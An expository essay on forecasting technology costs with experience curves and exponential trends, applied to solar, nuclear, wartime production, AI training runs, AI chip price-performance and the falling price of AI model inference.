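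Experts may be more useful when they assess a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and others, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project has to be customised. The researchers then assigned learning rates based on the record of older technologies with similar ratings. They checked the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), and the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method is promising for technologies too young to have a curve of their own, but the check was retrospective and these three technologies were already well known.

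### When costs stall or rise

Costs can rise for a time even on the best-known experience curves. Solar costs rose in the mid-2000s, when production inputs ran short, and again in early 2021, when the price of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells, shot up. In 2022, Way and colleagues wrote that the latest shortages were continuing. They argued that their method allows for such episodes because its estimate of yearly noise includes past price rises.

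A stall does the most harm to forecasts that rely on a few recent years. Suppose a cost has fallen by 10% a year for decades, then rises by 5% in each of two years. A forecaster who averages the last five yearly changes will expect a fall of only about 4% a year. After ten years, that forecast leaves 65% of the cost, while a return to the old trend would leave 35%. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, fitted one line to the whole record and so treated the recent rise as temporary, which proved correct. In this case the random walk, which is more accurate on average, would have done worse.

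Nobody can be sure during a stall whether it is temporary. Gambhir warned during the 2021 price rise that solar costs might hit a floor, since the materials in a panel cost something even if manufacturing becomes free. Way and colleagues reply that they know of no empirical evidence for floors, and that modellers have repeatedly set them too high. The argument for a floor seems sound to me for a given design, but the floor's level is hard to estimate because manufacturers can use less material or switch to a different one.

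Nuclear power shows that costs can also rise with experience for decades. Way and colleagues estimated from American data that the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 15% with each doubling of cumulative generation. The estimate is imprecise (an exponent of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.15), but the cost rose in every combination of data they tried. A planner who had assumed a typical learning rate of 20% would have forecast a cost three times too low after three doublings.

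Their explanation is that people learned from building reactors that the risks were greater than they had thought. Regulators then tightened safety standards and lenders charged more interest, so in this sense experience raised the cost. Way and colleagues doubted that one curve could describe both the 1970s and the 2010s, so in their scenarios they generously assumed that nuclear costs would stop rising.

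Nuclear power is an extreme case, but steady improvement is not the norm. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) reports that most learning rates in published studies lie between 5% and 40%, while those for minerals and fossil fuels are close to zero. Companies have captured carbon dioxide and stored it underground commercially for fifty years to extract more oil, but the process has not become cheaper. According to Way and colleagues' 2022 paper, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Experience curves are therefore useful for technologies that have already shown improvement, but they give little reason to expect that a new technology will improve.

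### Does production cause the fall in cost?

Governments have often justified subsidies for solar power by saying that more production makes panels cheaper. A good fit between cost and cumulative production isn't enough to show this. Lower prices attract buyers, so falling costs may also increase production, as the economist William Nordhaus argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014).

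Nordhaus's model has two equations. In the first, cost depends on cumulative production x and on time:

c = c₀ × x^(−b) × e^(−at)

The exponent b is the true effect of production, and a is the rate at which cost would fall anyway, for example because of discoveries in other industries. In the second, the quantity that people buy depends on the price and on time:

Q = D₀ × c^(−ε) × e^(dt)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is how much demand would grow if the price stayed constant.

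If growth is steady, cumulative production grows at the same rate as annual production. Call that rate g, and let m be the rate at which cost falls. The two equations then become

m = a + b × g

g = ε × m + d

Solving them and dividing m by g gives the exponent that an analyst would measure from the data:

w = (a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

This equals the true b only if a is zero, that is, if nothing but production lowers the cost.

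Solar modules, with their measured learning rate of 23%, show how large the gap could be. Suppose production has no effect on costs (b = 0), costs fall by the observed 0.121 a year on their own, ε is 1, and demand would grow by 0.197 a year at a constant price. Production then grows by 0.121 + 0.197 = 0.318 a year, as observed. The analyst would still measure a learning rate of 23%, but a subsidy that doubled cumulative production would not make panels cheaper.

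An intermediate case fits nearly as well. With b = 0.2, a = 0.06, d = 0.2 and ε = 1, cost falls by 0.125 a year and production grows by 0.325. The measured learning rate is again 23%, but the true one is 13%.

Adding a time trend to the regression seldom separates the effect of cumulative production from the effect of time, because cumulative production grows too smoothly. When Nordhaus tried it, the estimated exponents often changed more than tenfold and took on absurd values.

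### War production as a natural experiment

Getting around the problem requires a case in which buyers did not respond to price and production did not grow smoothly. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The army bought what it needed for combat, and an official review in 1943 stated that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In March 1942 the War Production Board dropped price from its criteria for awarding contracts and put speed of delivery first.

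Output also rose and fell abruptly, which lets the researchers separate the effect of production from the effect of time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and cut output sharply the next spring. The labour needed per car kept falling despite the cut.

The researchers assembled three datasets and estimated how cost changed with cumulative production, with and without a time trend. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft. The second has an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products. The third consists of price indices for the army's contracts. The table shows the learning rates calculated from the estimated exponents.

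| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 series | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Overall, production experience accounts for roughly half of the cost decline and time for the other half. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps this conclusion. In two of the three data sets, leaving out time nearly doubles the apparent learning rate, which is the error Nordhaus warned about. But experience still has an effect, which it would not if prices alone were driving production.

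The study also helps show how much of the apparent learning comes from economies of scale, which the 62-technology hindcasts left open. The current month's output had almost no effect on cost once the researchers accounted for time and experience.

The evidence from contract prices is weaker. It comes from only seven series, and the estimated effect of experience falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect disappears if each branch of the army has its own time trend. The result also depends on guesses about factories' prewar output, although the authors found that no plausible guess raised the share due to time above about 70%.

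A harder objection is that experience may stand in for something else that grew alongside it. The researchers had no monthly data on research spending, and factories bought a great deal of new machinery. Thompson's 2001 study of the Liberty cargo ships found that better capital equipment explained much of what people had taken for learning by doing. This may not matter to a government deciding on a subsidy, if the extra orders cause companies to invest in research and machines, but it does matter to anyone who expects the same savings from production without that investment.

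Results from bombers and trucks may not apply to solar panels, because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while panel makers keep changing theirs. If the half-and-half split did hold for solar modules, the true learning rate would be about 12% instead of 23%. The difference would show up when growth slows. If cumulative production grew at half its past rate for ten years, the cost would fall to 30% of today's level under Moore's law, 55% under Wright's law, and 40% under the half-and-half model.

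The case for building solar power quickly doesn't depend entirely on whether deployment itself lowers costs. When Way and colleagues replaced Wright's law with Moore's law in their energy scenarios, the fast transition was still the cheapest, and by a larger margin, because costs kept falling after deployment slowed. Under Moore's law, though, the savings would come from using a technology that was getting cheaper anyway, and a country that bought panels early would have done less to lower their price for everyone else.

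## The cost of training AI models

A developer trains an AI model by running a program for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The cost of the most expensive training run in the world, the record run, keeps rising. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability keeps falling. Both follow from the same identity:

training cost = computation used × price per unit of computation

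According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models, measured in floating-point operations, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At these rates, training cost grows by a factor of 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4, each year. Epoch AI's own estimate is 3.5.

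Training a model to a fixed level of ability takes less computation over time because researchers find better training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold each year. The price of computation also falls 1.49-fold each year as chips get cheaper, so the total cost falls by a factor of 2.8 × 1.49, or 4.2, each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $24 million in one year, $5.6 million in two and $1.3 million in three.

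The training costs of GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3 roughly fit a 4.2-fold fall per year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) puts the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million. Estimates based on chip rental prices were about twice as high on average, so a comparable rental figure for GPT-4 is about $80 million. At a 4.2-fold fall per year, that cost would drop to $6 million by December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. Alpha One Index's *AI Model Training Cost Index* estimates that V3 cost about $5.5 million to train. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 probably fell somewhat faster. The close match is partly luck, because chips barely became cheaper per unit of performance in those months.

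### Does algorithmic progress depend on time or on computation?

The eight-month halving is a naive exponential, with time as the only variable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions this because the computation used in training grew about 4.1-fold a year, so anything that improves with scale would also seem to improve with time. Sahal's identity makes it hard to separate time from production for much the same reason. The paper presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better division of computation between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger training runs.

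The two accounts give different forecasts if growth in computation slows. Suppose the 4.1-fold yearly growth in computation caused all of the 2.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency would then rise in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.74 (log 2.8 / log 4.1), so if computation grew only twofold a year, algorithms would improve 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Growth in computation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because researchers also find improvements that work at any scale. But some of the measured gains appear only in large runs, so someone training a small model shouldn't count on the full 4.2-fold yearly fall in cost.

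### Testing the price of computation

Of the quantities in this section, the price per unit of computation is most like the price of a solar panel, because factories make chips in large numbers and buyers pay for what the chips can do. Epoch AI published quarterly estimates for 24 AI chips from 2023 to 2025, including the dollars spent on each chip and its performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation. These figures are enough to calculate total output in computing power, which makes it possible to compare a constant yearly rate with an experience curve.

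A constant exponential trend fitted to the data gives 49% more performance per dollar each year, with an R-squared of 0.86. An experience curve on cumulative output since the start of 2023 gives a learning rate of 13%, with an R-squared of 0.71, but it omits AI chips sold before then. Estimating that earlier output with Lafond and colleagues' method, assuming output was already growing sixfold a year, raises the learning rate to about 17% and the R-squared to 0.79. The exponential trend fits slightly better with or without this estimate, but the data cover only twelve quarters.

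A hindcast is more informative. The table shows what each method would have predicted in mid-2024 for the last quarter of 2025. The first two methods use only the six quarters of data available then, with one exception: the experience curve also uses actual output through the end of 2025. The third starts from the mid-2024 value and applies an older estimate of the long-run rate, 38% a year, which Cottier and colleagues took from a 2023 study of AI hardware. Performance per dollar is relative to Nvidia's H100 chip at its 2025 price.

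| Forecast from mid-2024 | Performance per dollar, end of 2025 | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate from the six quarters | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Experience curve from the six quarters | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| Long-run rate of 38% a year | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| Outcome | 2.32 | 1 |

Both methods that relied on recent quarters were off by more than a factor of two after eighteen months. Performance per dollar had been nearly flat since early 2023 because most buyers were still purchasing the H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as they moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The older rate did better because it came from a record long enough to include several generations. Applied from the first quarter of 2023, it would have given 2.23 for the end of 2025, which is 4% too low. Solar forecasters faced a similar stall in the 2000s, and the long record gave better forecasts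 there too. Some of the older rate's accuracy is luck, since it describes a different measure, the performance of individual chips in one number format.

The two laws make different predictions when production growth changes, as it did in these data. Chip output, in computing power, grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. An experience curve would therefore predict slower gains in performance per dollar after 2023, but the gains sped up. With the allowance for earlier sales, cumulative output quadrupled between the first and last quarters of 2023 while performance per dollar fell by 2%. In 2025 cumulative output rose 3.4-fold and performance per dollar rose by 80%.

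This counts against Wright's law in its simple form, though not decisively. Chip designers need years to develop a new generation, so revenue from 2023 may have paid for some of the gains in 2025. A lagged experience curve could describe that, but three years of data are too few to test one. AI chip output may also be the wrong measure of experience, because AI chip makers draw on what the whole chip industry has learned, and AI chips are only part of that industry's production. Given the growth in AI chip output, the 44% learning rate that Lafond and colleagues found for transistors would have predicted more than a thirtyfold gain in performance per dollar, but the actual gain was 2.5-fold.

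Epoch AI's measure assigns nearly every chip a single price for its whole life, so it cannot show whether a given chip became cheaper as Nvidia made more of them. Prices also include the seller's profit, but Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, from its manufacturing partners at close to cost. The best TPU delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the main Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. A shift towards TPUs would raise average performance per dollar even if no chip improved, and one may be under way. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

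### Dearer memory and scarce chips

The quarterly series stops at the end of 2025, and there are signs that costs have since risen. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind of DRAM mounted next to the processor. According to an entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins it to the processor, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

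If the other components had kept the same price, the total component bill would have risen by 30% and spending on memory by 57%. But newer chips carry more memory, so some of the increase reflects better hardware rather than inflation. Buyers short of computing power have also paid extra for it. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing.

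These figures make it risky to extrapolate the doubling of 2025, though they aren't a price index and it would be premature to say that performance per dollar has stopped rising. A forecaster who extrapolated that doubling could repeat the mistake of mid-2024 in the opposite direction. The long-run rate of 38% to 49% a year is the safer default.

### Scoring the forecast of billion-dollar runs

Cottier and colleagues published their forecast of frontier training costs in May 2024. They estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models, each among the ten largest by computation at its release. They counted only the value that the chips lost during the run, because developers can reuse them, and added the cost of electricity. They assumed that chips lose value as better ones appear. A chip worth $30,000 at the start of a three-month run loses about 8% of its value, or $2,400. For GPT-4,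 this method gives an estimated cost of $40 million on hardware worth $800 million.

The cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices gave almost the same growth, 2.5-fold. Without the models trained on TPUs, whose cost the researchers had to guess, growth was about 2.9-fold. They then started from GPT-4 and extended the trend:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 = $1.1 billion

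where 3.8 is the number of years from March 2023 to the start of 2027. This is a naive exponential, and it gave the projection of a billion-dollar run by that date.

The best-documented expensive training run since then is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it took 246 million H100-hours, which would cost $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A calculation from depreciation and electricity, closer to Cottier and colleagues' method, gave the same figure. The table compares this cost with those implied by several growth rates, all starting from GPT-4's $40 million.

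| Growth a year | July 2025 | Start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (low end of the interval) | $200 million | $0.6 billion |
| 2.4 (central forecast) | $310 million | $1.1 billion |
| 2.9 (high end, and the rate without TPUs) | $480 million | $2.3 billion |
| 3.5 (Epoch AI's rate in 2026) | $740 million | $4.7 billion |
| Largest published estimate | $490 million | $490 million so far |

For July 2025, the central forecast was 1.6 times too low. That is a good result over more than two years, since a forecast of no change would have been 12 times too low. The growth rate without TPUs gave a forecast within about 3% of the estimate, though nobody in 2024 could have known to prefer it. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average growth rate. A prediction interval for a single run would be wider, because individual runs scatter widely around the trend.

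The projection for the start of 2027 looks worse on published evidence. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026, still shows a record training cost only about ten times that of GPT-4. If no larger run becomes known, the forecast will have been 2.3 times too high. That would still be a fair forecast by the standards of older technologies, for which Farmer and Lafond found typical errors of that size at longer horizons.

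The highest estimated training cost has not risen since July 2025, which could mean that costs are levelling off as on an S-curve or that developers are keeping them secret. Developers rarely publish what a run cost. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 rests largely on vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, "speculative". A billion-dollar run may therefore already have happened without anyone outside the company being able to estimate its cost. Epoch AI also produced both the forecast and most of the estimates that test it, so the comparison would not reveal an error they share, such as a wrong assumption about how fast chips lose value.

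Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had inside knowledge but predicted costs no better than the trend did. Cottier and colleagues cite his statement in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion within two years. *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?* (Shibu, 2024) reports that in July he said some models then in training cost "more like a billion". The largest published estimate a year later was about half of that, and by 2026 the $10 billion figure was some twenty times too high. Amodei may have been using a broader definition of cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that all the computation behind a model, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. On that basis, Grok 4 could have cost between $0.6 billion and $2 billion, before salaries.

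### Why an experience curve can't forecast a budget

Wright's law describes the cost of one unit of a product that stays roughly the same. Each record training run is a different product, and developers choose its size. One could still fit the formula. If cumulative computation grows fivefold a year and the cost of the record run grows 3.4-fold, the cost rises by about 69% with each doubling of cumulative computation. The cost rose because developers bought far more computation, even though each unit became cheaper. Taken literally, the fit would mean that developers get worse at training as they gain experience, much as the cost of nuclear power rose with each doubling of output.

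An experience curve can therefore help forecast the price in the identity at the start of this section, and how much a given budget will buy. It can't forecast the budget, which depends on how much revenue developers expect from a better model, how much investors will lend them, and what their competitors are doing.

Developers have spent very different amounts on competing models. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's list of large models. When Anthropic released it in February 2025, the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4 had reached $220 million. Other companies also held back from very large runs that year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that they put much of their computing power into experiments to find which training recipes work, so that a later large run would be worthwhile.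 It adds that Grok 4, despite its size, was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

The final training run has become a small part of a developer's spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which Epoch AI calculates as fourfold growth a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. A naive exponential fitted to company spending would therefore have kept working while the published record cost of a single run stood still. Company spending is the better measure for forecasting how much money AI developers will need, and the cost of the record run is more useful for judging who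 can afford to train a frontier model.

### What could bend the trend

Available capital will eventually limit the cost of training runs. If the cost of the most expensive run grows 3.5-fold a year from $490 million in mid-2025, it will reach about $260 billion after five years and $900 billion after six. At 2.4-fold growth, it will reach $900 billion after a little under nine years. Epoch AI estimates that all companies together currently invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI infrastructure. Exponential growth in training costs must therefore end by the early or mid-2030s unless the economy changes dramatically, but we can't tell from this limit how much earlier it will end.

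The evidence on financing is mixed. The five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on AI finances. The same page summarises a case study of Anthropic, which found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to the documents for its stock market listing (Forlini, 2026). A single billion-dollar run would have taken about 5% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

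Chip supply could slow growth before capital does. The computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computation in frontier runs, so each record run takes a larger share of the world's capacity. Grok 4 took only 0.13% of the roughly 190 billion H100-hours that the chips sold between 2023 and 2025 could deliver in a year of constant use. But chip supply limits everything a developer does, including research and serving customers. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to hold a much larger share of global computing power within a few years, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production. If growth in the computation used for training runs also slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the cost of the record run would grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 / 1.49).

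Part of the past growth came from lengthening training runs, which can't continue for much longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. Without longer runs, computation would grow 3.6-fold a year and costs about 2.4-fold, which happens to be the rate that Cottier and colleagues found. But developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

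More chips need more power. Electricity is cheap compared with the hardware, at 2% to 6% of the total cost of developing a model in Cottier and colleagues' detailed estimates. Building sites with enough power is difficult, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* profiles the data centre in Memphis where SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, keeps its chips. The profile gave the power for the site's computing equipment in August 2026 as 946 megawatts and the site's capital cost as $35.8 billion. By November, Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, a billion dollars buys 500 million hours, which the site could supply in two weeks if it did nothing else. Power may limit training runs in 2028 or 2029, but it can't explain why no billion-dollar run had become public by late 2026.

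Developers can also decide to wait, which is the hardest limit to forecast from past data. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the essay was a sequel to one from September that had called for slower AI development.

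OpenAI had paused training too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced the pause, and that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

A six-week delay to a training run has little effect on a cost forecast. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the delay lowers the trend by about 10%, and if they grow 3.5-fold, by about 13%. Both are far less than the ordinary variation in cost between runs. The delay can matter more for a forecast with a deadline. If the forecast is for a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027, a run that starts in January 2027 doesn't count, whatever it costs. The delay may also make the run more expensive if the company keeps adding chips while it waits.

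The record run is the most expensive across all developers, so one company's pause lowers the record only if that company would have set the next one. But a year-long pause by every leading developer would leave the record 2.4 to 3.5 times below its trend, which is larger than any error so far in Cottier and colleagues' forecast. No curve fitted to past costs could have predicted that shortfall.

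## The price of using AI models

Customers pay for every request to a model, whereas a developer pays for a training run once. Sellers charge per token, with a higher rate for the text the model writes (output) than for the text the customer sends (input). They publish these prices, but estimates of how fast prices change range from a 900-fold fall per year to an 18-fold rise, mainly because researchers hold different things constant.

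Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked list prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every developer. The price of a given model fell by about 14% a year. When they gave more weight to heavily used models, it rose by 11%, because two popular models had launched at promotional prices. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) forecasts the cost of running a model of fixed size. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models into price tiers. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of reaching a given benchmark score and the cost of running the record-holding model at each date.

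| What stays fixed | Yearly change | A $100 job after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The model (Zhang and colleagues) | falls 14% | $64 |
| The model's size (Gartner) | falls 37% | $25 |
| The price tier, here the cheapest (Du) | falls 47% | $15 |
| The benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | falls 5- to 10-fold | $0.80 to $0.10 |
| A place at the frontier (Gundlach and colleagues) | rises 3- to 18-fold | $2,700 to $580,000 |

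The rates cover different periods, and the last one can't continue for long. But a buyer who picks the wrong row will get the budget badly wrong even if that row's estimate is correct.

### The price of a benchmark score

The best-known estimate comes from Appenzeller (2024), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Welcome to LLMflation* compares the prices of the cheapest model in each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. In November 2021 that was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later it was a small open model at $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, the price had fallen 62-fold in the 20 months since GPT-4's release, or about 12-fold a year.

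Epoch AI applied a similar method to six benchmarks in 2025 and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. In the study's dated prices, the 900-fold rate matches the fall in the price of equalling GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens between May and December 2024. That is a 62-fold fall in seven months, measured from four models. Converting it to a yearly rate assumes that the price would have kept falling at that speed for another five months. The 9-fold rate comes from older, easier scores with about nineteen months of data.

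Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate of five- to tenfold is lower than Epoch AI's. The most important is that they measured the price of running a whole benchmark, while Epoch AI measured the price per token. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens to answer a question, and a new reasoning model charges $1 but needs 8,000. The price per token falls tenfold, but the price of the answer falls only from 1 cent to 0.8 cents. Their data also start in April 2024, which leaves out the market's earliest years, when prices may have fallen fastest, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI.

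They took prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and lists their prices, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. The third benchmark, AIME, consists of competition mathematics problems. They then fitted

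log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + noise

where t is time in years and logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)), which makes a step from 90% to 95% count for more than a step from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for a given score, so the model is a naive exponential with a correction for quality. On GPQA Diamond β₂ is about −1.67, a 5.3-fold fall.

The main estimates use only the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both price and score. The table shows how much prices fell per year.

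| Benchmark | Best-value models (90% interval) | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | too few models | 1.6-fold |

The interval for software engineering is wide enough to include a price rise. Programming is a large part of what people buy AI models for, but the evidence on it is the weakest of the three.

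The rate of decline also varies with the score. The price fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. Epoch AI saw the same pattern. Reaching a score is expensive when only the newest models can do it, and the price then falls quickly. Once small models have long been able to reach that score, the price has little room left to fall.

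### Algorithms, chips and profit margins

Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because models need less computation to give an equally good answer, or because sellers accept thinner margins. To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They attribute the difference between the overall fall and the open-weight fall to margins. They then divide the open-weight fall by the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% a year (1.43-fold), and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress:

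GPQA Diamond: 5.3 = 1.15 (margins) × 1.43 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms)

AIME: 11.7 = 2.5 (margins) × 1.43 (chips) × 3.3 (algorithms)

The figure for algorithms is nearly the same on both benchmarks, although their totals are very different, and it is close to the 2.8-fold yearly improvement in training algorithms. The agreement is partly luck, because the 90% interval for each benchmark's figure runs from about 1.5-fold to 7- or 8-fold.

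The split matters for forecasting because margins can't shrink forever. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier version of the work by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, points out that competition stops cutting prices once they reach cost, while technical progress could continue. If margins stopped shrinking, the AIME price decline would slow from 11.7-fold to 4.7-fold a year. After three years, a price forecast that extrapolated the faster rate would be 15 times too low. The argument assumes that hosts of open-weight models charge roughly what it costs to run them, and some may charge less.

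The estimate of hardware's share may be too low because it is based on computing power per dollar, and newer chips may be better at generating long answers than their raw computing power implies. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that global capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the world's chips had grown 2.6-fold. If something similar happened in 2024 and 2025, part of the threefold gain credited to algorithms came from chips.

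### The cost of running the best model

Someone who always uses the best model available faces the 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in cost. Gundlach and colleagues explain the rise with an example in which inference gets 10 times cheaper but a 1% better score takes 100 times as much inference, so setting a record costs 10 times more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

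Among the best-value models, about half the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond went together with more expensive inference. Scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 once the regression controlled for the cost of the run. The estimate of 3-fold to 18-fold is rough, since each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders.

Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that high inference costs may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so fast. That is right for a buyer whose task stays the same, but it doesn't help one whose competitors always use the newest model.

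### Price tiers

Du compiled 62 launch prices and other price records from 2020 to 2026 and fitted an exponential decline to the prices in each of three tiers. Flagship models cost more than $5 per million input tokens, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and economy models less than $0.50.

| Tier | Time for the price to halve | Yearly fall | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.10 years | 47% | 0.19 |
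| Mid | 1.55 years | 36% | 0.31 |
| Flagship | 3.59 years | 18% | 0.03 |

Based on the R-squared values, time explains less than a third of the variation in log prices within any tier, and almost none among flagships. Du attributes the flagship result to reasoning models, which cost an average of 31.5 times as much as other models.

A more basic problem is that Du defined the tiers by price and then measured how prices changed within them. Suppose the price of every ability falls tenfold a year, and each year developers launch new models at $10, $1 and $0.10. Each price buys far more ability than the year before, but the average price in each tier stays the same, so the regression would find no decline. A model that becomes cheap enough to leave its tier also drops out of that tier's average. If Du had applied the limits strictly, no mid-tier price could have fallen more than tenfold over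 the six years. But the mid-tier series includes GPT-4 at $30, well above the tier's upper limit, and early expensive models like this produce much of its decline. The half-lives are therefore a poor guide to how fast the price of a given ability falls.

Du also looked for a date at which the trend changed and found the strongest break in May 2024 (p = 0.005), the month OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its V2 model for $0.14 per million tokens. This p-value is too low, because Du tested many dates and reported the best one. The date is still plausible. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper also reported an irregular drop around then and suggested competition from cheap open models as the cause.

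### Did the fall slow down in 2025?

Du's productivity index, which measures quality per dollar, rose 4.1-fold between the first and last quarters of 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year. Taken at face value, these figures imply that progress nearly stopped.

The index is a weak test, because its quality score runs from 0 to 100 while prices vary by a factor of 15,000. A model that scores 35 and costs $0.01 gets a better ratio than one that scores 95 and costs $0.03. The cheapest models therefore largely determine the result, and better models at higher prices barely affect it. Gundlach and colleagues found a steep fall in data up to November 2025, but they fitted one rate to the whole period, so they can't rule out a slowdown towards the end.

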